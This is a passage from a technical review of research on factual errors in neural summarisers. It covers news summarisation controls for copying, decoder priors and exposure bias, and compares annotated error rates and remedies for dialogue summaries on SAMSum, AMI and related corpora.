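Goyal and colleagues therefore applied loss truncation to single tokens, skipping the 50% with the highest losses in the second half of training. One XSum reference says that the rugby player Jack Lam has signed a two-year contract "until 2018", but the article gives neither his first name nor the year. The method removed "Jack", "until" and "2018" from the loss. It wrongly kept "year", which is easy to predict after "two" even though the article does not give the length of the contract. Estimated error rates fell without an increase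 in copying. Truncating whole summaries, as Kang and Hashimoto did, brought no improvement. Goyal and colleagues suggest that three or four unsupported words in a 20-word summary raise its average loss too little for the method to skip it.

All these error rates come from automatic detectors, which may favour copied text. Such a bias could exaggerate the link between copying and errors on CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum. It matters less for the later increase on XSum, where copying hardly changed.

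### Rewording and faithfulness

Durmus, He and Diab (2020) also observed in *FEQA* that models make more errors when they reword more. When a method reduces errors, the result is therefore hard to interpret, because the method may simply have made the model copy more.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) built a control for this. They divided Gigaword's training pairs into four groups by coverage, the percentage of words in the reference headline that also occur in the source. They fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group and a fifth on all the pairs. Three crowdworkers then judged each model's headlines for the same 200 sources.

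| Training data | Coverage of the model's headlines | "Faithful" judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All pairs | 76.1% | 83.3% |

The first four rows show the faithfulness a model can reach just by changing how much it copies. A method improves on this only if it scores higher than these control models would at the same coverage. Loss truncation raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2% and coverage from 76.1% to 79.6%, but this was not an improvement by that standard, because a straight line between the two nearest control models gives 87.8% faithfulness at the higher coverage. Training only on words accepted by a detector like Goyal and Durrett's also fell short on Gigaword.

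Ladhak and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that such methods owe their gains mainly to copying. Along the same line, the increase in coverage would account for only about 0.6 of the 3.8 points of faithfulness that loss truncation gained. The ordinary model started well below the line and loss truncation brought it almost up to it, so a simple control does as well as loss truncation.

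Some of the gain in truthfulness that Matsumaru and colleagues found may also come from copying, because the share of headline words found in the source rose from 75% to 80% after cleaning.

Training on different quarters of the data is an intervention, but it changes more than the amount of rewording. A reference that shares few words with its source may paraphrase it well or add facts, and the quarter with the least copying presumably contains more additions. The drop to 71.8% therefore can't be attributed to paraphrase alone.

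Ladhak and colleagues also showed that a model can reword without making errors. For each source, they took the headlines from the four control models and picked the least extractive one that crowdworkers considered faithful. These headlines scored 98.0% for faithfulness with only 63.6% coverage. Real systems have no human judgements to guide this choice, but a trained selector also did slightly better than the ordinary model, with 84.2% faithfulness at 64.6% coverage.

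### What the decoder can write without the source

A decoder also learns which words tend to follow each other. When the source gives little guidance, the decoder may continue with words that commonly come next. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, measured how much each word of a summary depends on the source. At every step, they compared the next-word probabilities of a BART summariser given the article with those of the same summariser without the article, and with those of a BART model that had neither summarisation training nor the article.

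On XSum, 69.6% of tokens depended strongly on the article. For another 17.6%, both versions without the article gave nearly the same probabilities as the full model. Many of these tokens were prepositions and articles such as "the", but some were names. After "Sadiq", for example, the model was almost certain to write "Khan" with or without the article. For 2.1% of tokens, only the summariser gave nearly the same probabilities without the article, which indicates phrases memorised from XSum. One such phrase introduces a series of letters from African journalists and opens 0.5% of the training summaries.

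Xu and Durrett did not measure error rates, and their examples show that a word can be right or wrong whether or not it depends on the source. The model wrote "Khan" correctly without using the source. In another example, it combined two sentences about the dressage rider Charlotte Dujardin and her horse, and wrote that the rider, rather than the horse, was retiring. Reliance on general language patterns therefore explains extrinsic errors more naturally than intrinsic ones.

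Other researchers looked at the model's uncertainty, which they measured by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w) \log p(w)$$

Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, suggest that an uncertain model falls back on words that were frequent in training. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the model gives all its probability to one word and grows as it spreads the probability over more words. On the 500 annotated XSum references, BART's entropy averaged 3.12 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported words.

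A similar relation holds in other tasks. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, studied a model that describes tables in words. Judges rated 99.0% of its most certain sentences faithful to the table, but only 41.3% of its least certain ones. Fluency also fell, from 100% to 46%, so high uncertainty was associated with disfluent sentences as well as unfaithful ones.

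In summaries, uncertainty also increases with rewording. In *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) compared word pairs that occur in the source with pairs that do not. On CNN/DailyMail, median entropy was 0.95 for pairs from the source and 2.27 for new ones. High entropy before an unsupported word might therefore mean only that the word is new.

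Van der Poel and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the decoder. Whenever entropy exceeds a threshold, their method scores a candidate word by

$$\log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) - \lambda \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The second probability comes from a separate language model that is not given the source, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty mainly lowers the scores of words that would be likely after any source, so words that are likely because of this particular source keep most of their score.

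The effect on BART was tiny. One automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 0.126 to 0.128, and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. The researchers trust the measure that rose, because its checker was trained on XSum. But the penalty lowered the scores of supported and unsupported words in the references by the same average amount, 0.07. Only the first word of an unsupported passage had a larger drop, of 0.13. These results are weak support for a causal role in BART. In a Transformer without pretraining, the penalty lowered the scores of supported words by 0.35 and unsupported words by 0.50. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, later adapted the idea to penalise words typical of the source's topic, and report better faithfulness on XSum.

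### Exposure bias

During training, the model predicts each token using the correct earlier tokens of the reference. In use, it relies on its own earlier tokens instead. If one of these is wrong, the model is working from a sequence unlike those in training, and it may continue from the mistake instead of returning to the source. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

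Wang and Sennrich tested its effect on translation from German to English. They trained a Transformer on medical texts and then had it translate other kinds of text, including film subtitles and the Koran. It translated a verse against listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets. Two judges counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The rate was 33% to 35% on unfamiliar kinds of text and 1% to 2% on medical text.

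They then continued with minimum risk training, which has the model produce several translations and raises the probability of those closest to the reference. Hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another, based on 500 translations per system.

The probabilities suggest why. On unfamiliar text, the standard model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability than a random medical sentence only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the model's probabilities did not favour a return to the correct translation after a bad start. Widening the beam from 1 to 50 increased hallucinations, from 27% to 39% in one version, presumably because the search kept more bad openings.

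Minimum risk training does not isolate the effect of exposure bias, because it also replaces a loss on single tokens with a score for the whole sentence, which could itself help. Van der Poel and colleagues call the link between exposure bias and unsupported content tentative, and point out that the evidence comes from translation.

There are also reasons to doubt that exposure bias is a main cause of errors on XSum. Summarisers make most of their errors there on the same kind of article that they trained on, whereas Wang and Sennrich's system rarely hallucinated on familiar text. Their definition of hallucination was much narrower, however. BART learns to give unsupported words such as "Party" a higher probability even when all the preceding words come from the reference, so it can go wrong without first making a mistake of its own. Minimum risk training would not remove this problem, because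 it would still give a better score to summaries that resemble an unsupported reference.

### Pretrained and prompted models

Pretraining does not protect a model from bad references. Goyal and Durrett's experiment and Ladhak and colleagues' control models both used BART, so the evidence on references and rewording applies directly to fine-tuned pretrained models. The evidence that exposure bias causes unsupported content in pretrained summarisers is weaker, because Wang and Sennrich's translation system had no comparable pretraining.

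These experiments apply less directly to prompted large language models, because they all trained or fine-tuned a model on pairs of inputs and outputs. A model that receives only an instruction has not been fine-tuned on XSum's references, so it can't have learned from them to add a first name or a date to almost every summary. If those references cause many of the errors on XSum, a prompted model should add such details less often on the same articles. It may still have learned from unsupported summaries elsewhere in its training data.

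The other explanations apply more easily to prompted models, though this is only an inference. A prompted model still generates each word from the prompt and its own earlier words, so it can complete a familiar name or phrase that the source doesn't contain. It can also misstate the source when rewording it.

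## Error counts and error types in dialogue summaries, 2019 to 2023

Until 2019, there was very little data for training neural networks to summarise conversations. AMI was small, and a corpus of online arguments had only 45 dialogues. SAMSum, released in 2019, was large enough for training and became one of the most widely used tests of dialogue summarisers. In *A Survey on Dialogue Summarization*, Feng, Feng and Qin (2021) credit it with quickly starting a line of research on chats, and count nearly 100 papers on dialogue summarisation over the preceding five years.

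Most of this work compared models by ROUGE, although the first results on SAMSum had already shown that ROUGE can miss serious errors. In one chat, Randolph asks Maya to buy him earplugs. A model wrote "randolph will buy some earplugs for maya", which got a ROUGE-1 of 0.63. Gliwa and colleagues had two linguists rate 150 summaries from three models as poor (−1), partly relevant or mistaken (0), or good (1). The average was −0.5, even though the ROUGE scores were higher than those of news summaries. The ratings combine factual errors with poor choice of content, so they don't give an error rate.

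### The first error types

Chen and Yang (2020), in *Multi-View Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Conversational Structure for Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, sorted errors by type. Their multi-view model is a version of BART that receives each chat divided in two ways, by topic and by stage (opening, intentions, discussion and conclusion). They compared its summaries of 100 SAMSum chats, and those of simpler versions of BART, with the reference summaries.

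| Fault | BART, undivided chat | Multi-view BART |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information: omits content of the reference | 46% | 37% |
| Redundancy: adds content that the reference lacks | 44% | 13% |
| Wrong reference: gives an action or place to the wrong speaker | 33% | 27% |
| Incorrect reasoning: draws a wrong conclusion from the chat | 28% | 24% |
| Wrong gendered pronoun | 6% | 6% |
| None of these | 19% | 24% |

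Missing information was the most common fault of the multi-view model. By this count, 76% of its summaries had a fault, but not every fault is a factual inconsistency. An omission does not necessarily make a summary false, and a "redundant" detail may be true but missing from the reference summary. The other three types are factual errors. Because one summary can have several, the share with at least one of the three is between 27% and 57%.

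Chen and Yang conclude that the multi-view model made the fewest errors of all the versions. It had the fewest omissions and redundancies, but a version that divided chats only by stage had slightly fewer wrong references (26%) and reasoning errors (22%). Differences of a few percentage points in a sample of 100 summaries could easily be due to chance.

### Where the claim about dialogue comes from

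The claim that dialogue has its own causes of error comes from Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021). They write in *CONFIT* that, unlike in news, the challenges relate more to "dialogue flow modeling, informal interactions between speakers, and complex coreference resolution".

Tang and colleagues annotated summaries of just 19 SAMSum chats. Four models summarised each chat: two copies of BART trained with different random seeds, a BART with added information about conversational structure (S-BART), and a model without pretraining. Tang and colleagues sorted the errors in these 76 summaries into eight types. About 45% of all errors were either missing information or wrong references.

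The annotation supports a much narrower claim. It included no news summaries, so the contrast with news depends on Pagnoni and colleagues' separate study, which used different error types. None of the eight types distinguishes errors caused by slang or the flow of the conversation. The 45% also includes omissions, which are not coreference errors.

Even "wrong reference" is broader than coreference, because it covers any summary that puts one person's name in place of another's, as well as pronouns with a wrong or missing antecedent. In one of the paper's examples, the summary reads "Darlene asked Mohit about the test" where the reference summary has Mohit asking Darlene. This sentence has no pronoun to resolve, and Pagnoni and colleagues would have called the mistake an entity error.

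Tang and colleagues then annotated a larger set of summaries, covering 100 SAMSum chats and 20 AMI meetings, to test a training method meant to reduce these errors. The table gives the share of summaries with each type of error for the three ordinary models. One of these, T5, is another pretrained Transformer.

| Error type | BART, SAMSum | PEGASUS, SAMSum | T5, SAMSum | BART, AMI | PEGASUS, AMI | T5, AMI |
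|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 55% | 56% | 63% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Redundant information | 12% | 7% | 7% | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Wrong reference | 37% | 25% | 46% | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Circumstance (such as a date, time or place) | 14% | 16% | 8% | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| Negation | 4% | 7% | 1% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Object (a wrong thing, not a wrong person) | 10% | 4% | 2% | 45% | 45% | 55% |
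| Tense | 2% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Modality ("is cancelled" for "may be cancelled") | 6% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 20% |

On SAMSum, wrong references were by far the most common error type apart from omissions. On AMI, object errors were more common than wrong references for all three models, so confusion between people was not the main problem in meetings. But the AMI rates come from only 20 meetings, so each summary accounts for five percentage points. Most error rates are higher on AMI than on SAMSum, at least partly because AMI summaries are much longer.

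These figures are also limited because the error types are defined by comparing a summary with its reference, although the annotators could see the dialogue. In one chat, someone has crashed into a red Honda like Mike's, and Mike's friend Ernest is relieved that the car wasn't Mike's. The annotator marked all six summaries of this chat as missing information, probably because none mentioned Ernest's relief. Readers of these summaries would miss a detail but not be misled.

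Six of the seven annotators also co-wrote the paper. They did not know which model had written which summary, which makes the comparison between models fairer, but their standard could still be too strict or too lenient for every model. The paper reports each error type separately, so the share of summaries with at least one factual error is unknown.

### Judging summaries against the chat

In *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object to CONFIT's method. They argue that a reference summary cannot substitute for the whole dialogue and may itself be wrong, and that missing or redundant information should not count as a factual error.

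Their own annotation covers 150 chats from SAMSum's test set, with five summaries of each: the human reference and the output of four models. Two people judged each summary against the chat, and a third decided when they disagreed about whether it had an error. In one chat, Fiona doesn't know what to give her father for his birthday, and Jonathan suggests paintball because her father likes military films. Wang and colleagues use it to illustrate five error types:

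- A subject-object error has the wrong person or thing doing or receiving the action, as when Jonathan is the one who doesn't know what to give.
- A pronoun error makes Fiona "he".
- A negation error has the father hating military things.
- A particulars error gets a detail wrong, such as a Christmas gift instead of a birthday gift.
- A hallucination, in their narrower sense of the word, is an event that the chat doesn't contain, such as Jonathan inviting Fiona to a film.

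A sixth type, "other", covers the rest.

Depending on the model, 36% to 50% of summaries had at least one error. Subject-object errors were the most common type, followed by particulars errors. In one dialogue, a child called Freddie asks "Nanna" whether she is coming to visit, and Winnie, who is Nanna, replies that Nanna has broken her leg. One model treated Winnie and Nanna as two people and wrote that "Winnie's Nanna has broken her leg".

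Plain BART had the lowest error rate. The other three models were versions of BART with additions meant to improve it on dialogue: Chen and Yang's multi-view model; Coref-BART, which receives links between names and pronouns; and CondigSum, which is trained to follow changes of topic. They had higher ROUGE scores than plain BART, but their error rates were around ten points higher. A ten-point gap between two models on 150 chats is only weak evidence, but later studies found the same pattern.

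Wang and colleagues also found errors in 17% of the human references. Given the sample of 150, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 24%. They attribute these errors to the way SAMSum was made, with one person writing each summary and nobody verifying it. Some were typing mistakes, which models rarely make.

### Larger samples and single sentences

In the largest of these annotations, *Reference Matters*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023) annotated 4,000 summaries. They took 500 chats from SAMSum and 500 conversations from DialogSum, each summarised by four models. These included UniLM, a general pretrained Transformer, and CODS, a dialogue model that first writes a sketch of the summary. Trained college students marked the wrong words, named the type of error and corrected each summary with as few changes as possible.

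| Corpus | BART | UniLM | Multi-view BART | CODS | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 26.0% | 51.2% | 37.0% | 44.4% | 39.7% |
| DialogSum | 31.2% | 44.8% | 58.0% | 40.6% | 43.7% |

The overall error rate was about 40%, but the models differed widely. Multi-view BART again made more errors than plain BART, and with 500 conversations per corpus, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. Its ROUGE-1 score on SAMSum was only slightly higher than plain BART's, 54.1 against 53.0, when Feng and colleagues scored published models with the same program.

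The students classified errors using Pagnoni and colleagues' types, and found entity and predicate errors most often. They made few changes when they corrected the summaries. On BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, the faulty SAMSum summaries scored 0.84 against their corrected versions but 0.43 against the references. Most differences between a faulty summary and its reference are therefore not factual errors, which is a good reason not to judge a summary's consistency by comparing it with the reference.

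The fourth annotation uses the sentence as its unit. In *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023) introduce DiaSumFact, a set of 475 summaries with 1,340 sentences. It covers 60 SAMSum chats with summaries by five models and 60 QMSum queries with summaries by three models, with six different models in all. A trial with crowdworkers produced no meaningful results, so they recruited 12 graduate students, who worked in pairs. Before discussion, the pairs' agreement on whether a sentence had an error was only fair to moderate (kappa 0.39 to 0.59). Each pair then settled its disagreements in a meeting with one of the authors.

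One study found errors in 33.3% of summary sentences on SAMSum and 41.9% on QMSum. For QMSum, the models received only the passages relevant to each query, which averaged 356 tokens, so the figure is not an error rate for summaries of whole meetings. QMSum summary sentences were also more than twice as long as those on SAMSum (26 tokens against 11), which gave each one more chances to contain an error. QMSum summaries had about 1.6 faulty sentences per 100 tokens, compared with about 2.9 for SAMSum.

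Of the 555 errors in DiaSumFact, 256 were entity errors and only 62 (11%) were coreference errors, under a stricter definition than Tang and colleagues used. Coreference errors and wrong links between statements together made up 11.3% of the faulty sentences on SAMSum and 24.0% on QMSum. Zhu and colleagues explain that models trained on QMSum copy large pieces of the transcript, including pronouns that no longer have anything to refer to. On chats, the models mainly got people, things and actions wrong, and most of these errors count as coreference errors only under the broader definition.

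BART again had the lowest rate, with errors in 24.0% of its SAMSum sentences. S-BART and CondigSum fell between BART and GPT-3, which had the highest rate at 58.7%. GPT-3 was also the only model on SAMSum that added material more often than it distorted the chat. The researchers used a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 called Curie and sampled each word in proportion to its probability, which probably increased the errors because this method sometimes selects improbable words.

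BART's 24.0% in DiaSumFact is a share of sentences, and it disagrees with the 26.0% of summaries in Gao and colleagues' study. SAMSum summaries in DiaSumFact average 2.6 sentences, so about 51% of them would contain an error if errors were independent. The share would be around 26% only if nearly every faulty summary were wrong in every sentence. Wang and colleagues report errors in about 36% of BART's summaries on the same corpus, and Tang and colleagues found wrong references alone in 37%. The four groups used different samples and did not all use the same fine-tuned version of BART, but part of the spread must come from how strictly they judged.

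### Large language models on the same 150 chats

*Exploring the Factual Consistency in Dialogue Comprehension of Large Language Models* (She, Huang and colleagues, 2023) evaluates prompted language models' summaries of Wang and colleagues' 150 chats. Its annotation, DIAC-Sum, uses the same error types except "other". Five annotators judged 750 summaries from five models, and a later table adds GPT-4.

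| Model | Summaries with an error |
|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 40.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 34.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 25.3% |
| Flan-T5-11B | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 16.0% |
| GPT-4 | 11.3% |

The average is 26.8% for the first five models, the figure given in the abstract, and 24.2% when GPT-4 is included. Neither average is the result for a single system. Flan-T5 had an advantage because its training data included SAMSum. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the 2023 versions.

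The researchers rejected any summary with vague phrases such as "the group" and had the model write another. This makes the summaries easier to check, but it may also raise the error rate, because a model can't name the wrong person when it writes "the group".

She and colleagues conclude that invented events are much more common in large language models than in the earlier BART models, but this holds only for Alpaca and the two Vicuna models, which invented events in 7% to 19% of summaries, compared with 5.3% for the BART-based models. Flan-T5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so in about 3%. ChatGPT's most common errors were wrong pronouns (5.3%), followed by subject-object and particulars errors (4.7% each).

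They also turned the errors from this study and Wang and colleagues' into 1,484 questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one. In one chat, Maya asks Boris to bring in the clothes, and Boris, who isn't home, says he will tell Brian to do it. When asked who will bring them in, ChatGPT wrongly chose Boris. ChatGPT got 26.1% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 18.5% wrong. Alpaca got 48.5% wrong, which is hardly better than guessing. These rates are not comparable with error rates for summaries, because every question concerns a point that some summariser had already got wrong.

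### How omissions and faulty references affect the rates

| Study | Corpus and models | Sample | Judges | Unit of counting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Yang | SAMSum, multi-view BART | 100 summaries | The researchers | Summary with any fault, including omissions | 76% |
| Tang and colleagues | SAMSum, three models | 100 summaries per model | Seven volunteers, six of them authors | Summary with a wrong reference | 25% to 46% |
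| Tang and colleagues | AMI, three models | 20 summaries per model | Seven volunteers, six of them authors | Summary with a wrong reference | 35% to 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | SAMSum, four BART models | 150 summaries per model | Two annotators, a third for disagreements | Summary with a factual error | 36% to 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | SAMSum, human references | 150 summaries | Two annotators, a third for disagreements | Summary with a factual error | 17% |
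| Zhu and colleagues | SAMSum, five models | 757 sentences | Pairs of graduate students, with an author | Sentence with a factual error | 33% (24% to 59% by model) |
| Zhu and colleagues | QMSum, three models | 583 sentences | Pairs of graduate students, with an author | Sentence with a factual error | 42% |
| Gao and colleagues | SAMSum, four models | 2,000 summaries | College students | Summary with a factual error | 40% (26% to 51% by model) |
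| Gao and colleagues | DialogSum, four models | 2,000 summaries | College students | Summary with a factual error | 44% (31% to 58% by model) |
| She and colleagues | SAMSum, six large language models | 150 chats | Five annotators | Summary with a factual error | 24% (11% to 40% by model) |

Counting omissions as errors raises the rates considerably. Tang and colleagues found missing information in 55% of BART's summaries on SAMSum, so at least that share would count as faulty. For factual errors alone, Gao and colleagues found 26% and Wang and colleagues found 36%. On AMI, the share including omissions would be at least 90%. The main counts for news did not treat omissions as errors, so a comparison that includes them only for dialogue will make dialogue look harder than it is.

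The error rate of the human-written reference summaries is uncertain. She et al. attribute a figure of 9.3% to Wang et al., whose own paper gives 17%. The lower figure comes from a table that omits the "other" error type, so it may leave out typing mistakes and similar slips. ChatGPT's error rate of 16.0% is slightly better than the references' if theirs is 17%, but clearly worse if it is 9.3%.

In a sample of 100 chats, between 9 and 17 references would therefore contain an error. An annotator who relied on those references could mark a correct summary as wrong, or accept one that repeats the reference's error. Wang, Gao, Zhu, She and their colleagues avoided this problem by having annotators judge each summary against the dialogue.

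Models can also learn to make errors from faulty references, as they do on XSum, but this probably explains less on SAMSum. Far fewer of SAMSum's references are faulty, and only 0.7% contain an invented event, according to She et al.'s breakdown. Most of the other faulty ones confuse people, pronouns or details, and these errors are too scattered for a model to learn much from them.

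## Which features of conversation cause the errors: tests from 2020 to 2026

Researchers have blamed errors in dialogue summaries on at least five features of conversation:

- "I" and "you" refer to someone else whenever the speaker changes.
- A single fact may be spread over a question, an answer and a correction.
- People talk informally, and transcripts contain typing or speech-recognition errors.
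- A summary has to turn first-person talk into a third-person report.
- People refuse proposals or leave them open, so a summary can easily get a "not" or a "may" wrong.

The evidence is strongest for the changing speakers and weakest for the unsettled proposals, with the other three in between in the order above.

Researchers can test which of these features causes errors by altering one of them, or helping the model with it, and measuring the errors again. This gives stronger evidence than counting errors, which can't settle the question because the same error can have different causes. Wang and colleagues found that the most common errors on SAMSum involved the wrong person or thing, and attributed this to information scattered over several speakers and turns. But a model could also name the wrong person because it misread a pronoun or a piece of slang.

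### "I" and "you" change with the speaker

In one SAMSum chat, Max asks Payton for good sites to buy clothes. When he later asks what Payton likes to buy, Payton names clothes and books and adds, "I absolutely love reading!" BART's summary describes Payton as looking for places to buy clothes and ends with "Max likes reading books". BART swaps the speakers in both statements. To avoid these errors, a model has to connect each "I" with the name at the start of the turn.

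Tang and colleagues designed their training method, CONFIT, partly to teach models this connection. It adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss $L$:

$$J = L + \alpha L_{con} + \beta L_{self}$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each extra term counts. $L_{con}$ is a contrastive loss, which trains the model to represent correct and faulty summaries differently. The correct versions are paraphrases of the reference, made by translating it into another language and back. For the faulty versions, the researchers swap nouns or verbs within the reference. They also have the model summarise a damaged dialogue, in which they have hidden the numbers, deleted 30% of the sentences, or let BART guess replacements for people and things mentioned more than once. If $c_i$ is the decoder's vector for summary $i$, the loss is

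$$L_{con} = -\sum_{j} \log \frac{\exp(\cos(c_i, c_j))}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\cos(c_i, c_k))}$$

Here $j$ runs over the other correct versions and $k$ over all the other versions, correct and faulty. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose the only other versions are a paraphrase, with a cosine of 0.9 to the reference, and a version with swapped names, with a cosine of 0.8. The loss is then about 0.64. If training lowers the faulty version's cosine to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.40.

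$L_{self}$ is the same-speaker loss. The method picks random pairs of tokens and of utterances from the dialogue, and a classifier predicts from the encoder's vectors whether both came from the same speaker. The loss is high when the classifier gives the right answer a low probability. If Hannah and Amanda both say "I", the encoder must give the two words different vectors for the classifier to predict correctly.

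On SAMSum, the share of summaries with a wrong reference, such as one person in place of another, fell from 37% to 17% for BART and from 46% to 13% for T5. These drops are large for samples of 100 chats, but PEGASUS's smaller drop, from 25% to 18%, could be chance.

Tang and colleagues think the same-speaker loss probably caused the drop, but they always applied both losses together. The contrastive loss also targets wrong references, because some of the faulty summaries it uses have swapped names. A general improvement in the summaries could explain part of the drop, since T5 also omitted less. It can't explain all of it, because T5's errors about things other than people rose from 2% to 7%. The method therefore seems to have reduced errors about people in particular.

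The paper's abstract reports a significant reduction in "all kinds of factual errors" on both corpora, but the results on AMI meetings do not support this. Wrong references fell from 35% to 30% for BART and PEGASUS, a difference of one meeting in 20, and stayed at 50% for T5. Human ratings of faithfulness rose for all three models, but an automatic score fell. The sample may be too small to reveal a real improvement. The models also had far less training data, since the whole AMI corpus contains 137 meetings, while SAMSum has 14,732 training chats.

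### Giving the model coreference links

In *Coreference-Aware Dialogue Summarization*, Liu, Shi and Chen (2021) gave BART information about which words refer to the same person or thing. They ran an existing coreference program on each chat, but it had been trained on documents and made typical mistakes on dialogue, such as leaving the speaker's name out of the group of words referring to that speaker. They reduced the incorrect links by about 19% by combining the output of several models, adding missing speakers and merging split groups.

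They tested three ways of passing the links to the summariser:

- **Graph layers** follow the encoder and update the vector of each mention using the mentions linked to it.
- **An extra attention step** mixes each word's vector $h_i$ with the average $a_i$ of all the vectors in its group: $h_i^A = \lambda h_i + (1 - \lambda) a_i$. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.7, so "I" in one of Payton's turns becomes 70% itself and 30% an average of all mentions of Payton.
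- **Replaced attention heads** build the links into BART itself. Each layer of its encoder has 12 heads, which are attention mechanisms working in parallel. The researchers found the head in each of the last two layers whose weights most resembled the coreference links, and substituted the links for those weights.

The researchers checked summaries of 100 chats themselves and found that wrong references fell from 22% to 12% with the attention step and to 14% with the other two methods. These drops are borderline statistically significant. Redundant information changed the most, falling from 26% to 4% with the attention step. All three models also wrote shorter summaries than plain BART, which gave them fewer opportunities to make mistakes.

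The paper's examples are less favourable than its counts. In one chat, Ann congratulates Julie and Sue. The coreference program wrongly linked "you" and "my girl" to Julie, and the summary then had Ann and Julie congratulating Sue. In another, Ivan wants Eric to come to his brother's wedding. Eric isn't sure his parents will let him, and Ivan offers to "take care of" them, meaning he will persuade them. In the coreference-aware summary, Eric "can't take care of his parents", but Liu and colleagues classify it as correct.

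In the later annotation by Wang and colleagues, coreference-aware BART wrote more faulty summaries than plain BART. If missing coreference links were the main cause of errors, supplying them should have reduced the errors, so the result is evidence against the idea that resolving each pronoun would be enough. A model can have the right links in its encoder and still choose the wrong subject when it writes the sentence. The evidence isn't decisive, though, because some of the supplied links were wrong and the sample was small. Model size could also matter, since Liu and colleagues built most of their models on a smaller version of BART. A follow-up, *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023), chose the attention heads differently and raised BART's ROUGE scores by about 2%, but ROUGE is a poor measure of whether a summary gets right who did what.

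### Planning which people to mention

Liu and Chen (2021), in *Controllable Neural Dialogue Summarization with Personal Named Entity Planning*, gave BART a list of names before the chat. During training, the list contains the names that appear in both the chat and the reference summary, in the order in which the summary mentions them. When the model is used without a reference summary, the list contains either everyone named in the chat or one person of interest. The full system adds coreference links and 4,000 training examples in which the names of two people of the same gender are swapped. The swaps are meant to stop the model from associating a name with particular actions.

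With everyone on the list, the number of summaries with missing information fell from 17 to 6 out of 50. Wrong references stayed at 11 until Liu and Chen added the coreference links and exchanged names, which reduced them to 8. The summaries with the list were about a quarter longer, so an unchanged count is a slight improvement per word. With a single person on the list, there were 14 wrong references before these additions and 11 after. Liu and Chen write that planning led to significantly fewer errors "at all fronts", but their counts show a clear improvement only for missing information.

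| Study | Help given to the model | Model and corpus | Summaries judged | Wrong references before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Contrastive and same-speaker losses | BART, SAMSum | 100 | 37% | 17% |
| Tang and colleagues | Contrastive and same-speaker losses | PEGASUS, SAMSum | 100 | 25% | 18% |
| Tang and colleagues | Contrastive and same-speaker losses | T5, SAMSum | 100 | 46% | 13% |
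| Tang and colleagues | Contrastive and same-speaker losses | BART, AMI | 20 | 35% | 30% |
| Tang and colleagues | Contrastive and same-speaker losses | PEGASUS, AMI | 20 | 35% | 30% |
| Tang and colleagues | Contrastive and same-speaker losses | T5, AMI | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | Coreference links, by three methods | BART, SAMSum | 100 | 22% | 12% to 14% |
| Liu and Chen | List of everyone in the chat | BART, SAMSum | 50 | 22% | 22% |
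| Liu and Chen | List, coreference links and exchanged names | BART, SAMSum | 50 | 22% | 16% |

### Removing the speakers' names

An experiment can also make the speakers harder to identify. Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026) did this with transcripts of French political debates in *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*. In one transcript, the moderator asks Nicolas Sarkozy for his solutions, but François Hollande speaks next, promising to raise an allowance for schoolchildren by 25%. Without the speakers' names, "I will raise" directly follows the question to Sarkozy, and a summariser could easily credit him with Hollande's promise.

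The researchers removed the names, punctuation and capital letters, and then imitated speech-recognition errors by inserting interjections and replacing words with similar-sounding or unknown ones. They also cut up the text and merged the pieces to imitate faults in their own system. With a simple prompt, the ROUGE-1 score of Mistral-7B fell from 44.4 to 29.5, and that of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 33.2 to 19.4. (The paper also reports a fall in Mistral's ROUGE-L from 23.2 to 5.0. The 5.0 is probably a misprint, since Mistral scored 15.9 on the same noisy debates with a slightly different prompt and a similar ROUGE-1.)

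Abrougui and colleagues then compared the two kinds of noise on their two best systems. Normalisation, which presumably removes speakers' names as well as punctuation and capitals, did more damage than recognition errors. This is consistent with speaker identity mattering, but the experiment did not test the removal of names alone.

A fine-tuned DeepSeek model identified all the speakers in 48.3% of the noisy debates, and Mistral, prompted to work step by step, did so in only 17.2%. On five real debates from the researchers' company, the DeepSeek model sometimes attributed quotations to politicians from its fine-tuning data. The paper gives no figures for speaker identification on the clean debates, so these errors can't all be attributed to the noise.

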